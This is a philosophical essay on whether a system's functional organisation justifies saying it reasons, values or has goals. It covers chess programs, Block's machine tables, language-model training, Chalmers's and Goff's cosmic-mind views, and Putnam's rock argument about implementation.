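# Functional structure and the attribution of reasoning, values and goals

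## The question and the terms it turns on

The functional organisation of a system is the pattern of causal relations among its inputs, inner states and outputs, regardless of what the system is made of. Brains and vending machines both have one. Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind have argued over how much about a system this pattern determines. If someone knew a system's functional organisation completely and nothing else about it, could they justifiably say that it reasons, that it has goals, or that it values anything?

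People already attribute goals to chess programs, so these programs make a good first case. A player whose attack has just failed might say that the program wanted to protect its queen. The remark helps the player guess the next move. It could be literally true of the program, a convenient way of talking, or a mistake.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett comes closest to saying that such attributions state facts. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires when treating it as a rational agent (the "intentional stance") reveals patterns in its behaviour that are otherwise very hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) applies this view to a chess machine. If the machine's play is very hard to work out from its programmed strategies but fairly easy to predict by assuming it wants to defend its queen, then on Dennett's view the machine has beliefs. Dennett accepts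 this conclusion, though he admits it is unintuitive.

Instrumentalists about belief give the "convenience" answer that attributions of belief are useful but may never be strictly true. They think this about people as well, though, so their answer doesn't distinguish the program from its human opponent. Anyone who thinks the human really wants to win while the program only "wants" to needs a further reason. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended such attributions more strongly in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that ascribing wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively", and that people sometimes cannot express what they know about the machine's state without it.

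The case for "mistake" comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*. He starts from a story of Dennett's about a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate as a prediction, since one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the program had the content "I should get my queen out early". Cummins works through several ways in which this could happen:

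- The program contains an instruction to move the queen out early, and simply executes it.
- The program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and its queen last, but it scores moves for aggression. Few early moves score well, so it reaches the queen too soon.
- The program fights for the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Here, Cummins remarks, the goal is really the opponent's.

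The program plays the same way in each case. In the first case, Cummins denies that it believes it should move the queen out, because executing a rule is different from believing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but it doesn't believe anything about stretching. On his account, a belief has to be a representation in the system that can be used as a premise in reasoning and corrected by evidence. His objection leaves room for attributing other beliefs to the program, which might well meet that standard for the positions of the pieces, since it does represent them.

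### Roles and what fills them

Cummins's programs behave alike but differ inside, which raises the question of what "inside" means when the material does not matter. MIT's philosophy course *24.09 Minds and Machines* uses the mousetrap as the simplest case. Anything that reliably turns a live mouse into a caught one is a mousetrap, whatever is inside it. By contrast, what a vending machine does with the next coin depends on how many coins it already has, so a description of it has to include inner states.

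In *What is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) describes an even smaller machine of this second kind. It receives a series of "1"s and, after each one, outputs whether the total so far is odd or even. It has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

| Current state | Output on receiving a "1" | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Odd" | S2 |
| S2 | "Even" | S1 |

The machine starts in S1, so when it receives the first "1", it emits "Odd" and moves to S2. When it receives the second, it emits "Even" and returns to S1. The table fully describes the machine's functional organisation.

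Now ask what S1 is. Block's answer is that its nature is entirely relational. Written out, a machine *x* is in S1 just in case:

∃P ∃Q [(P, "1") → ("Odd", Q); (Q, "1") → ("Even", P); and *x* is in P].

Each arrow leads from a state and an input to the resulting output and next state. In words, there are two states, P and Q, that relate to each other and to the inputs and outputs as the table specifies, and the machine is in P. The formula leaves open what P and Q are. P would be a gear position in a mechanical machine and a circuit state in an electronic one. S1 is the causal role, and the gear position or circuit state that fills it is its realiser. The same kind of transistor could fill different roles in different machines, so nobody can tell its role by examining the transistor alone.

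Behaviour does not determine functional organisation either. A second machine could keep a running total of the "1"s and check whether the total is odd. It would give the same answers as Block's machine, but its functional organisation would be different, because it would enter a new state with every "1", while Block's machine alternates between two states.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are like S1. What makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is its role, meaning its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states, regardless of what the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude theory of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state and, unless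 some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this theory, all and only creatures with a state that plays this role can be in pain, including any Martians or androids that have one. Functionalists usually describe the role of belief along these lines: believing that an action would bring about a result, together with wanting that result and having no stronger contrary desire, typically causes an intention to act.

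Functionalists disagree about what the mental state is. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state that plays the pain role. Realiser functionalists identify it with whatever plays that role in a given creature, which in the stock example for humans is the firing of certain nerve fibres (C-fibres). Neither group thinks that just any machine table is enough for a mental state, and their claims concern tables vastly more complicated than a simple machine's. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, a longer essay under the same title, describes a Coke machine whose two states one could label a desire for a dollar and a desire for fifty cents, but adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything.

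### Necessary, sufficient, or good evidence

People who say that functional organisation "matters" for thinking may mean that nothing thinks without the right organisation, that anything with the right organisation thinks, or that finding the organisation in a system is a good reason to believe that it thinks. To separate these claims, we can ask whether the army of people in one of Block's examples thinks. Two people could run the odd-even machine together, each taking charge of one state. In the same way, a vast army could in principle run the functional organisation of a human mind, acting as the brain of a robot body that reacts to the world as a person would.

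Suppose first that thinking requires both this organisation and consciousness, and that the army as a whole is not conscious. The organisation is then necessary for thinking but not sufficient. It may also be poor evidence of thinking. If only one in a thousand systems with this organisation were conscious, a new system with it would have a one in a thousand chance of thinking. That is higher than the zero chance for a system without the organisation, but too low to justify saying that the new system thinks.

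Suppose instead that the organisation is sufficient for thinking, so that the army does think. It need not be necessary, because an octopus or a Martian with quite a different organisation might think too. Sufficiency and evidence are harder to separate. Anyone who knows that the organisation guarantees thinking, and that the army has it, has as good a reason as there could be to believe that the army thinks. Someone lacks this reason only if they don't know one of those two facts. For example, a passer-by who chats with the robot cannot use the guarantee if she does not know that the organisation is there.

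Or suppose that thinking depends on some feature of living brains, and that this feature nearly always accompanies the organisation in the animals people have studied. The organisation is then a good sign of thinking, even though the army has it and does not think, and some odd creature thinks without it.

Functionalism, as its defenders usually put it, combines the first two claims in the phrase "all and only". Refuting either would not refute the third. A similar point applies to the earlier behaviourist attempt to define pain by dispositions to behave. Block reports Hilary Putnam's argument against it. A perfect actor could be in pain yet have all the behavioural dispositions of someone who isn't, and a perfect pretender could have all the dispositions of someone in pain yet feel nothing. So pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain, but doctors still use it to find out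 where it hurts.

The evidential claim alone is enough to justify saying that a system reasons or has goals. Most of the classic arguments are for something stronger. But the evidence linking organisation to thought comes from humans and other animals, and people disagree about how far it applies to an army, a computer program, or the cosmic mind imagined by the philosopher David Chalmers, which consists only of the structure of physics.

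### Goals, beliefs, reasoning, valuing

So far "thinking" has covered several things, and a system might have some of them without the others. A system has a goal to the extent that its pursuit of some outcome explains what it does. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) briefly defines a belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. Reasoning is moving from some beliefs to a conclusion that they support. Thomas Hobbes thought in 1651 that it was "nothing but reckoning", a kind of adding and subtracting, but many later philosophers have thought it requires more. Valuing something is caring about it in a way that goes beyond tending to bring it about, though philosophers disagree about what more is needed. One can make a fair case that a chess program has the goal of checkmate and something like a belief that a bishop attacks the queen, and perhaps that it reasons its way to moving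 the queen away. It is much less clear what would make it true that the program cares about the queen.

Philosophers class beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. Hoping, fearing and believing that it will rain tomorrow are three different attitudes to the same proposition. Beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit". Someone who believes that it is raining when it is dry has made an error, but someone who wants it to rain when it is dry has not, or not in the same way.

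All of this seems, at first, separate from phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. A functional account of believing that it will rain looks more achievable than a functional account of what a headache feels like, and many functionalists have treated the two as different problems. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein make a similar separation for chatbots, asking about beliefs, desires and intentions and leaving "full-fledged consciousness" as something further. But some philosophers, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, think that thoughts and beliefs have a felt character too. If they are right, an account of belief that leaves out experience may be leaving out part of belief.

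### Behaviour or inner representations

Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what it is to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, hold that a system has them if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that are best explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. As Goldstein and Levinstein put the view, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. On this view, beliefs and desires are attributed together, and what happens inside the system has no direct importance. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something requires an inner state that represents it and plays the right causal role in the system. Cummins's test for the chess program is representationalist.

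An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference. An alien called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. Nobody knows what is in his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and the interpretationist thinks we can say so without scanning his head. A representationalist can agree that Rudolfo's conduct is strong evidence of the belief, but thinks a scan could in principle show that he doesn't have it.

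Interpretationism and representationalism are both compatible with functionalism, and Fodor and Dennett have both been functionalists of a sort. But the two views call for different evidence. An interpretationist will want to know how the system behaves across many situations and whether one set of goals keeps explaining that behavior, while a representationalist will want to examine the system's internal workings.

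### What a language model is

Examining a modern AI system is different from reading a chess program's rules, because the system is a neural network, a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers repeatedly run it on examples, measure how far its results are from the right answers, and have the computer adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, a method called gradient descent. For a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the examples are stretches of existing text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates a token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and a further calculation refines it. The model uses the last token's final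 list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a fairly probable one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations. They are temporary, whereas the weights stay as training left them. In a second phase of training, called fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

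The activations correspond roughly to Block's machine being in S1 or S2, and the weights to its table. Block wrote his table himself, but a learned system is one whose inner workings come out of training, so nobody writes its table. Engineers choose the network's layout and the training procedure, and can inspect every number that results, but they still have to find out what roles those numbers play.

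## Chalmers's cosmic mind and its lack of rationality

In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers imagines a single mind underlying the whole universe. It is conscious by hypothesis, but its experiences have only the structure that physicists find in the world, and he worries that it would hardly think, value or reason at all. A chess program raises the opposite doubt, since anyone can inspect its organisation but it is unclear whether anything mental goes with it.

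### How a mind could underlie physics

Chalmers uses "idealism" for the thesis that the universe is fundamentally mental, so that every concrete fact holds because of some mental facts. In the version that interests him, the physical world exists whether or not any of us observes it, but it is made of something mental. He mostly sets aside the version associated with Bishop Berkeley, in which tables exist only insofar as they appear to someone.

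Physicists describe what matter does. In *Did the universe design itself?*, Goff (2018) points out that they characterise mass, for example, by dispositions such as attracting other things and resisting acceleration. That leaves open what the thing with these dispositions is like in itself. Bertrand Russell pressed this point in the 1920s, and philosophers call a view "Russellian" if it fills this gap with consciousness, or with something that explains consciousness.

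A toy universe shows how this could work. Suppose the universe is a long row of cells, each either on or off. At each time step, each cell switches or stays as it is, depending on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Someone who knew all the physics of this universe would know its structure (how the cells are arranged) and its dynamics (how they change), but not what being "on" consists in. Her physics would still be true if the row were the visual field of a single mind, with "on" a patch of red, "off" a patch of green, and each pattern of patches bringing about the next.

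Replacing the row with the fields or the wave function of real physics gives Russellian cosmopsychism. On this view, the experiences of one cosmic subject realise the physical properties of the universe by having the structure and playing the causal roles of those properties. They realise them in the same sense that a gear position or a circuit state could realise state S1 of the odd-even machine. If the cosmic subject's mental states also account for every other concrete fact, including the facts about human minds, the view is cosmic idealism.

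Chalmers thinks the cosmic experiences most likely resemble no human experience, but he allows that they might be something like vision, a stream of conscious thought, or acts of imagination.

Chalmers offers motivations for this view but not a proof. Materialists have trouble explaining consciousness in physical terms. Dualists, who treat consciousness as separate from matter, have trouble explaining how it could affect anything physical if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause. If experience is what plays the physical roles, it can be irreducible and still have physical effects, without any change to physics.

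One could also give each particle its own small mind, but then the distance between two particles would have to be an experiential relation between two separate subjects, and it is very hard to say what that could be. Such relations are familiar within a single mind, as when one patch in my visual field is to the left of another. Quantum mechanics also fits one large mind better than many small ones, because it assigns some properties to whole systems, perhaps to the whole universe, and not to single particles.

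### The austerity problem

The mind whose visual field is the row of cells sees red and green patches, which change by a fixed rule. If its states have only the structure of the row, it is hard to see how it could wonder what the rule is or want more red.

Chalmers raises this worry about the real universe and calls it the austerity problem. He needs only a few sentences for it. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

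1. The cosmic mind's experiences have the structure and dynamics of physics, and it has no other mental states.
2. There seems to be little or no rationality in the structure and dynamics of physics.
3. A mind thinks, values and reasons only as far as the structure and dynamics of its states allow.
4. So the cosmic mind seems to do very little thinking, valuing or reasoning, and is very unlike a mind as we normally think of one.
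5. It isn't clear why a cosmic mind, if there is one, should be as austere as this.

Chalmers never states step 3, but without something like it the lack of rationality in physics would tell us nothing about the mind.

Chalmers concludes only that there "seems" to be very little thinking, valuing or reasoning in the cosmic mind. He doesn't claim that an austere mind is impossible, or that it wouldn't be a mind. In step 5 he expresses puzzlement, because someone who learned that there was a mind behind the universe would expect more of it than this. He counts this problem against cosmic idealism, but still judges the view the most promising kind of idealism, and about as promising as any version of panpsychism (the view that some fundamental physical entities have mental states). His support is qualified, since he also thinks that every position on the mind-body problem is implausible and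 that one of them must be true.

### Adding more to the cosmic mind

A cosmic idealist can accept the austere mind or deny step 1 by positing a richer one. Chalmers calls the second option enriched Russellian cosmopsychism. On this view, the cosmic subject has experiences with the structure of physics and other mental states with further structure of their own.

Chalmers says the enriched view has an excess baggage problem. It adds structure to the world that physics gives no reason to expect and that doesn't help constitute anything physical. Suppose the mind in the toy universe gets bored with its patches. If the boredom never changes a patch, it has no effect that an observer could find. If it does change one, the rule she found for the cells has exceptions, and none have turned up so far. Chalmers worries about the first possibility in the real universe, where the extra states might have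 no effect on the world we observe.

Chalmers also describes a model that avoids this problem. The cosmic subject is a rational being somewhat like a person, but vastly more intelligent. It is interested in what would happen in universes of various kinds, so it simulates them in its imagination. Our universe is one of these simulations. The imaginative states have the structure and dynamics of physics because the subject is imagining a universe that works that way. The extra states, which include the subject's values and reasoning, keep the simulation going. The drawback, Chalmers says, is that the states making up our universe become "something of a sideshow" in the subject's mind.

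A person could do this on a small scale by running the row of cells in her head. The imagined cells would be no more intelligent than cells on paper. She would do the reasoning, with thoughts that are not part of the row. So on this model, step 2 holds, and the rationality lies outside the structure of physics.

Chalmers sketches a reason to think that something like the model is true by adapting Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If intelligent life creates many simulated universes, most beings live in simulations. Most simulators may be superintelligent, and they might run their simulations in their own minds instead of on separate computers. Most beings would then live in universes that consist of some mind's states. This argument assumes a good deal about where superintelligent beings would run their simulations. As Chalmers admits, it also leads only to a view related to cosmic idealism,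 because the simulating states need not be conscious, they may have a non-mental basis, and the simulator would underlie our universe but not the whole cosmos it lives in.

### What the argument assumes

Chalmers doubts that the cosmic mind thinks much, even though it has ample experience, because of the structure of its states. So anyone who finds the austerity problem compelling already assumes that experience is not enough for thinking, and that a thinker needs the right organisation, or at least that lacking it is evidence against thinking.

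It doesn't follow that the right organisation would be enough. Testing that would require a system with the organisation of a reasoner but no experience, and the cosmic mind is conscious throughout.

The argument is also more convincing about reasoning than about thinking. Chalmers allows that the cosmic experiences might be a stream of conscious thought that mirrors the physical dynamics. Suppose that in the toy universe "on" is the thought that seven is prime and "off" is the thought that snow is white. The mind then has a constant stream of true thoughts. But each new thought occurs because of the rule about neighbouring cells, never because earlier thoughts support it, so the mind thinks, in a way, without reasoning. A functionalist would object that a state with so few connections to other states couldn't be the thought that seven is prime, whatever it felt like. Someone who believes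 that thoughts have a felt character of their own, and that this character can fix what they are about, might accept the example.

The cosmic mind might similarly have values. Chalmers discusses the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's proposal that experiences ground certain dispositions by their nature, as pain grounds a disposition to avoid things. He uses it to explain where physical dispositions come from. But if the cosmic mind moves from one state to the next in something like the way pain moves an animal away from a fire, it would have a kind of aversion, and we couldn't tell this from the equations. Whether aversion amounts to valuing depends on what valuing requires, which is a separate dispute. Still, the structure of physics seems to be a worse guide to what the cosmic mind cares about than to whether it draws conclusions.

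### The brains inside the universe

Step 2 is also open to an objection that Chalmers does not raise. The structure of physics includes the structure of everything physical, including human brains. If the cosmic mind's states match the whole structure of physics, then some of them match, neuron for neuron, the brain of an accountant adding up a column of figures. So some of the structure of physics is the structure of a reasoner.

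The toy universe makes the mistake easy to see. Each cell responds only to itself and its neighbours, yet with certain rules, a long enough row can contain a pattern that works as a computer. Someone who looked only at the rule might well say that there was no calculation, because finding it requires looking at a large stretch of the row.

I think the cosmic mind's rationality depends on whether it reasons when the accountant does, not on how much of the universe is made up of brains. Someone might still call its rationality "little" because brains are a tiny share of the universe. But a person who gains weight doesn't reason less, even though their brain is now a smaller share of their body.

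Wholes inherit some activities from their parts. I hold a cup because my hand holds it, and I digest lunch because my stomach and intestines do. But a train doesn't solve a crossword when one of its passengers does. One difference seems to be whether the whole can use the result. When I work out a sum, I can say the answer, remember it, act on it and use it in working out something else. The passenger's answer to a crossword clue has no effect on how the train runs. But if the driver works out that she must brake now to stop at the next station, her conclusion controls the train, and it is less implausible to say that the train and driver together have worked something out.

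The accountant's total affects her spreadsheet and her client's tax bill. It makes almost no difference outside a small region of one planet, and none that depends on its being the right total. By this test, the universe resembles the train with the passenger. Block's example of an army that implements the organisation of a human mind supports the same conclusion. If that army thinks, it does so because of how its soldiers' actions fit together, so a soldier's private thoughts about dinner aren't the army's thoughts.

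Cosmic idealists can't leave it there, though, because they hold that the accountant's mind is somehow made out of the cosmic one. Chalmers calls the question of how this could happen the constitution problem, and thinks it very serious. The answer affects who is doing the reasoning:

- On one view, which he calls identity cosmopsychism, each of us simply is the cosmic subject. The accountant reasons, she is the cosmic subject, and so the cosmic subject reasons.
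- On another, human subjects are distinct from the cosmic subject but exist as parts of it, or as something like whirlpools in it. Then the question of the train and the passenger remains open.
- On a third, human minds are fundamental in their own right. This gives up cosmic idealism in the strict sense, and lets the accountant do her own reasoning, even though the cosmic mind has states that match her brain.

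Identity cosmopsychism has to explain how the accountant and I can be the same subject when the accountant isn't having my experiences. Chalmers suggests that its defenders say the cosmic subject is fragmented, somewhat like a person with dissociative identity disorder. It has everyone's experiences, but in having the accountant's, it has no access to mine. Chalmers finds this massively revisionary but coherent, and thinks it is one of the more promising approaches to the constitution problem. If a cosmic idealist accepts this view, the cosmic mind reasons whenever anybody does, but it reasons in billions of disconnected pieces, many of which contradict each other.

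The universe also had no brains for billions of years. So even if the objection succeeds, it implies that the cosmic mind started reasoning quite recently, and someone puzzled by step 5 will still be puzzled by the long period before that. The objection does show that step 2 is too broad. A cosmic idealist who wants to press the austerity problem should say that the universe as a whole is not organised as a reasoner, even though some of its parts are.

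### Cosmic minds that do not deliberate

Some philosophers who believe in a cosmic mind accept that it is austere. Goff used to be one of them. In his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality* he suggested that the universe's consciousness is a "mess", with no thought or rationality in it. The following year he wrote that human thought and agency came out of millions of years of evolution, and that since the universe did not evolve by natural selection, one might doubt that it has them. On this view, the cosmic mind is austere because it never went through a process that would have made it otherwise, which directly answers step 5.

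The idealist philosopher Bernardo Kastrup holds a similar view. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (2017), he claims only that raw experience is associated with the universe as a whole. He explicitly doesn't claim that the universe has cognition, which he defines as the capacity to acquire knowledge or understanding. He accepts that it can't integrate information as a brain does, because signals take too long to cross such great distances. He also thinks we shouldn't expect universal consciousness to be as fickle as ours, since our thoughts and feelings are unstable because of the evolutionary pressures on our ancestors. The patterns in universal consciousness could be as regular as the laws of nature, which in his view are how those patterns look to us from outside.

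In a recorded conversation with the biologists Richard Watson and Michael Levin, published by Thoughtforms Life as *Bernardo Kastrup Richard Watson and Mike Levin conversation 1*, Kastrup argues that higher mental functions were not all there from the beginning, even if consciousness was. His example is an amoeba, which doesn't deliberate or reflect on itself.

It is less clear whether Kastrup's cosmic mind has thoughts. *The Universe in Consciousness* (Kastrup 2018) takes the human psyche as the best available sample of how cosmic consciousness works, and describes a cosmic mind whose thoughts and feelings evoke one another. A feeling brings up an idea, the idea triggers a memory, and the memory inspires another thought. This is more than raw experience, and it fits poorly with his earlier warning against reading human traits into the universe. But such association doesn't require deliberation.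 The smell of soup can remind me of my grandmother without my concluding anything from it. So Kastrup does seem to accept a cosmic mind that doesn't deliberate. He also thinks that people, who do deliberate, are dissociated parts of that same consciousness, so his denial of deliberation has to be about the rest of it, and about the time before there were any such parts.

Not all of Kastrup's supporters agree with him. Grego (2025), in *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind*, reports Kastrup's view that universal consciousness is most likely not "meta-conscious", meaning it isn't aware of itself and has no deliberate intentions. Kastrup's evidence is that self-aware minds appeared only after billions of years of cosmic and biological history. Grego objects that an idealist shouldn't appeal to this history, because on Kastrup's own theory the physical world is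 only an appearance of something mental. I think an editor's note to the essay gives a good reply, which is that physical evolution is how certain mental processes look to us, so if they look like a slow development of self-awareness, that is probably what they were.

Grego prefers evidence from meditation, mystical experience and similar experiences, in which people have reported meeting a compassionate and purposeful ground of existence. But the people who report this have purposes themselves, and might easily see purpose in whatever they experience.

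### Goff's universe that acts for reasons

Goff gave up the idea of a mess because of fine-tuning, the apparent fact that several numbers in physics had to fall in a very narrow range for life to be possible. One of them, 0.007, measures the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. At 0.006 or less, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and at 0.008 or more, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Either way, Goff says, there would have been no complex chemistry and so no life. He quotes the physicist Lee Smolin's estimate that the chance of all the numbers falling in the ranges life needs is 1 in 10<sup>229</sup>.

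A mess with a brute tendency to produce the right numbers wouldn't help, because the tendency would be as great a fluke as the numbers. So Goff proposes "agentive cosmopsychism", on which the universe is an agent that recognises and responds to reasons. On this view, the laws in force during the universe's first 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds settled the general form of the later laws but left the numbers open. The universe chose numbers that allow intelligent life because such life is of great value. It has acted for reasons ever since, but it can do only what the laws of physics permit.

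Goff thinks this explanation is better than the two usual ones, God and a multiverse. He argues that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have made a world with so much suffering, whereas a universe with limited powers may have done its best. On the multiverse explanation, there are enormously many universes, and ours happens to have the right numbers. Goff follows the physicist Roger Penrose in objecting that most observers would then be brains that formed briefly by chance out of disorder, but we seem to live in a large and orderly universe.

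Goff also assumes that fine-tuning needs an explanation, and he ties this to the claim that life is objectively valuable. If life matters only to those of us who happen to like it, he says, there is nothing to explain. Someone who doubts objective value can therefore reject the assumption on which his argument for the cosmic agent rests.

Agentive cosmopsychism also challenges the austerity problem, specifically step 3. Goff treats the capacity to respond to reasons as basic, so it doesn't depend on any more fundamental structure, and he argues that it is consistent with everything we observe. We observe only regularities in what things do, and these could be produced by blind causal powers or by a rational agent with very few options. A chess player with only one legal move will make it, and so would a program that picks its moves at random. Similarly, if the laws leave the universe only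 one way to go on, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it acted for a reason. The lack of rationality in physics therefore doesn't refute Goff's view, but nearly all of physics is no evidence for it either. The support has to come from the universe's first moment, when it had several options.

At that moment the universe also needs to know what its options would lead to. Goff therefore gives it a basic disposition to represent the complete future consequences of every choice available to it. He admits that positing these representations is a considerable drawback, though he thinks positing a vast collection of unobservable universes would be a bigger one. In Chalmers's terms, the representations look like enrichment, because they are mental structure that physicists have not found. Goff can defend them only because they help explain something. So although he makes responsiveness to reasons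 a basic capacity, the universe still needs a great deal of inner structure to use that capacity to plan for life.

*On Philip Goff's case for agentive cosmopsychism* (Chan and Chan, 2024) argues that two important premises of Goff's argument are dubious and not rationally acceptable. A hostile post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism* (2018), objects that the laws of physics can't both limit the universe's choice and be what it chooses. The article Goff published later that year contains an answer, because in it the early laws fix only the form of the later ones and the universe chooses only the numbers.

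Agentive cosmopsychism still has to explain why the universe started out with just the powers it needed to choose well. *Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* draws on a neglected argument by the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano to argue that the universe would need certain precise features to fine-tune itself, and that agentive cosmopsychism can't explain why it has them. Goff could reply with his argument that a flawless capacity to recognise reasons is simpler than a flawed one, since a flaw would raise the question of why it was that flaw and not another. But he acknowledges that the same argument would favour unlimited power, which he gives up because of the suffering in the world. That leaves the universe with a very particular set of limits, which still need to be explained.

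Goff developed the idea further in his 2023 book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe*, where he identifies the agent with the universe's wave function and attributes to particles a simple kind of rational response. A critical review, Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)*, asks what in the early universe could have functioned as a nervous system. A tiger needs a complicated nervous system to catch its prey, and comparing all the possible laws of physics is surely harder.

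In the 2018 article, Goff suggests that the universe may be directly acquainted with its own causal power. Grasping a power means grasping the states it could bring about. Each of those states includes a further power, which the universe would also grasp, and so on into the future. If so, the universe never has to work out the consequences of its choices, because it is aware of them all from the start. That would explain how it manages without a brain, but it would also mean that it does very little reasoning. It would be like a chess player who sees every continuation of the game at once and picks the best without inferring one thing from another.

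## When a system really has a functional organisation

A long enough row of on-off cells can contain a working computer, but the cells aren't labelled, so anyone who claims to have found one needs a scheme for matching patterns of cells to the computer's states. If every scheme is acceptable, they will find computers everywhere. If they ignore the cells and judge only by the output, they may credit the row with inner workings it lacks. Philosophers have described an extreme case of each mistake: a rock that supposedly runs every program, and a machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

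### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them, like Block's odd-even machine. An open system, such as a rock, is one that outside influences can reach. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and answers it. He takes Putnam to mean that a system implements an automaton if one can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the physical states cause one another in the order the table requires.

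Suppose an automaton has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B, and suppose we watch a rock for four minutes from noon. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let r1 be the set of all the total physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the set for the second minute, and so on.

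| Time | State of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | B |

We can now define one physical state as "being in r1 or r3" and another as "being in r2 or r4". The rock alternates between these two states over the four minutes, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. The labels never conflict, because the rock is never in the same precise state in two different minutes. The same method works for any other automaton. To get the sequence A, B, C, A, we would group r1 with r4 and label r2 and r3 separately. For a program with a billion steps, we would only need to divide the four minutes into a billion intervals.

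If having a mind just means implementing the right automaton, then the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that this kind of functionalism can't be the basis for a theory of mind. John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He said that under the right interpretation, his wall implements WordStar, an early word processor. He took this to show that computation isn't part of physics, and that what a thing computes depends on who is describing it.

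Chalmers doesn't rely on the common first objection that "being in r1 or r3" isn't a real state of the rock. He thinks nobody has an objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones that would work here, and the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock to a single run of the automaton, not to the automaton itself. An automaton's table covers every state it could be in. A system implements the automaton only if, whenever it was in the state labelled A, it would go on to the state labelled B, however it had reached A.

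The rock fails this test even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have warmed less and entered a state that belongs to none of the four collections. Putnam argues that the rock's state fixed what came next, but he takes for granted everything that reached the rock from outside during the following minutes. Chalmers calls this cheating, because the earlier state is supposed to settle the later one.

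The rock also fails to implement transitions the automaton could have made but didn't. If the automaton has two further states, C and D, which also alternate, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers points out that a videotape of someone's life has the same defect, since it goes through the right sequence but could not have gone through any other.

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. He supposes that the rock has a clock, meaning a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at its setting. The successive clock states are labelled A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Under this labelling, if the rock had been in C, it would have gone on to D. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

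He replies that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, each state can lead to only one next state, and a clock can reproduce that sequence. A thinker must be able to move to different states depending on what happens to it.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. They behave alike but seem to have very different organisations. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a tape on which it lists every input it has received. Each possible list is a distinct physical state, so one can label it with the state that the prime-tester would have reached after those inputs. Under this labelling, all the required transitions hold, including the ones that never occur, so the first machine implements the prime-tester. By the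 same reasoning, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if they both carried a dial and a video camera.

### Building states from separate parts

Chalmers attributes this result to the automaton's states, which are single labels with no internal structure. He instead proposes a combinatorial state automaton, whose overall state is a list of the states of many components. Each component changes state according to its own rule, which can depend on the states of the others. To implement this automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component.

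A row of three cells, in which each cell comes on if exactly one of the other two was on a moment ago, has eight possible overall states. If these are treated as just eight labels, a clock and a dial are enough to implement the row. To implement it as a combinatorial automaton, though, the rock needs three distinct regions, each with an "on" and an "off" state, that would change correctly from all eight combinations. If someone switched only the second region, the first and third would have to respond. With a hundred cells, the regions would have to change correctly from about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

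The tape of past inputs no longer helps much either. The first cell's next state depends on the second and third cells, so a tape in the first region would have to record what the other two had been doing. The same is true of the other regions, so each region has to copy the records of all three at every step. The records triple in length with each step, and after 100 steps they are 3<sup>100</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>) times their original length. An automaton complex enough to describe a brain has far more than three components, and Chalmers calculates that its fake implementation would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

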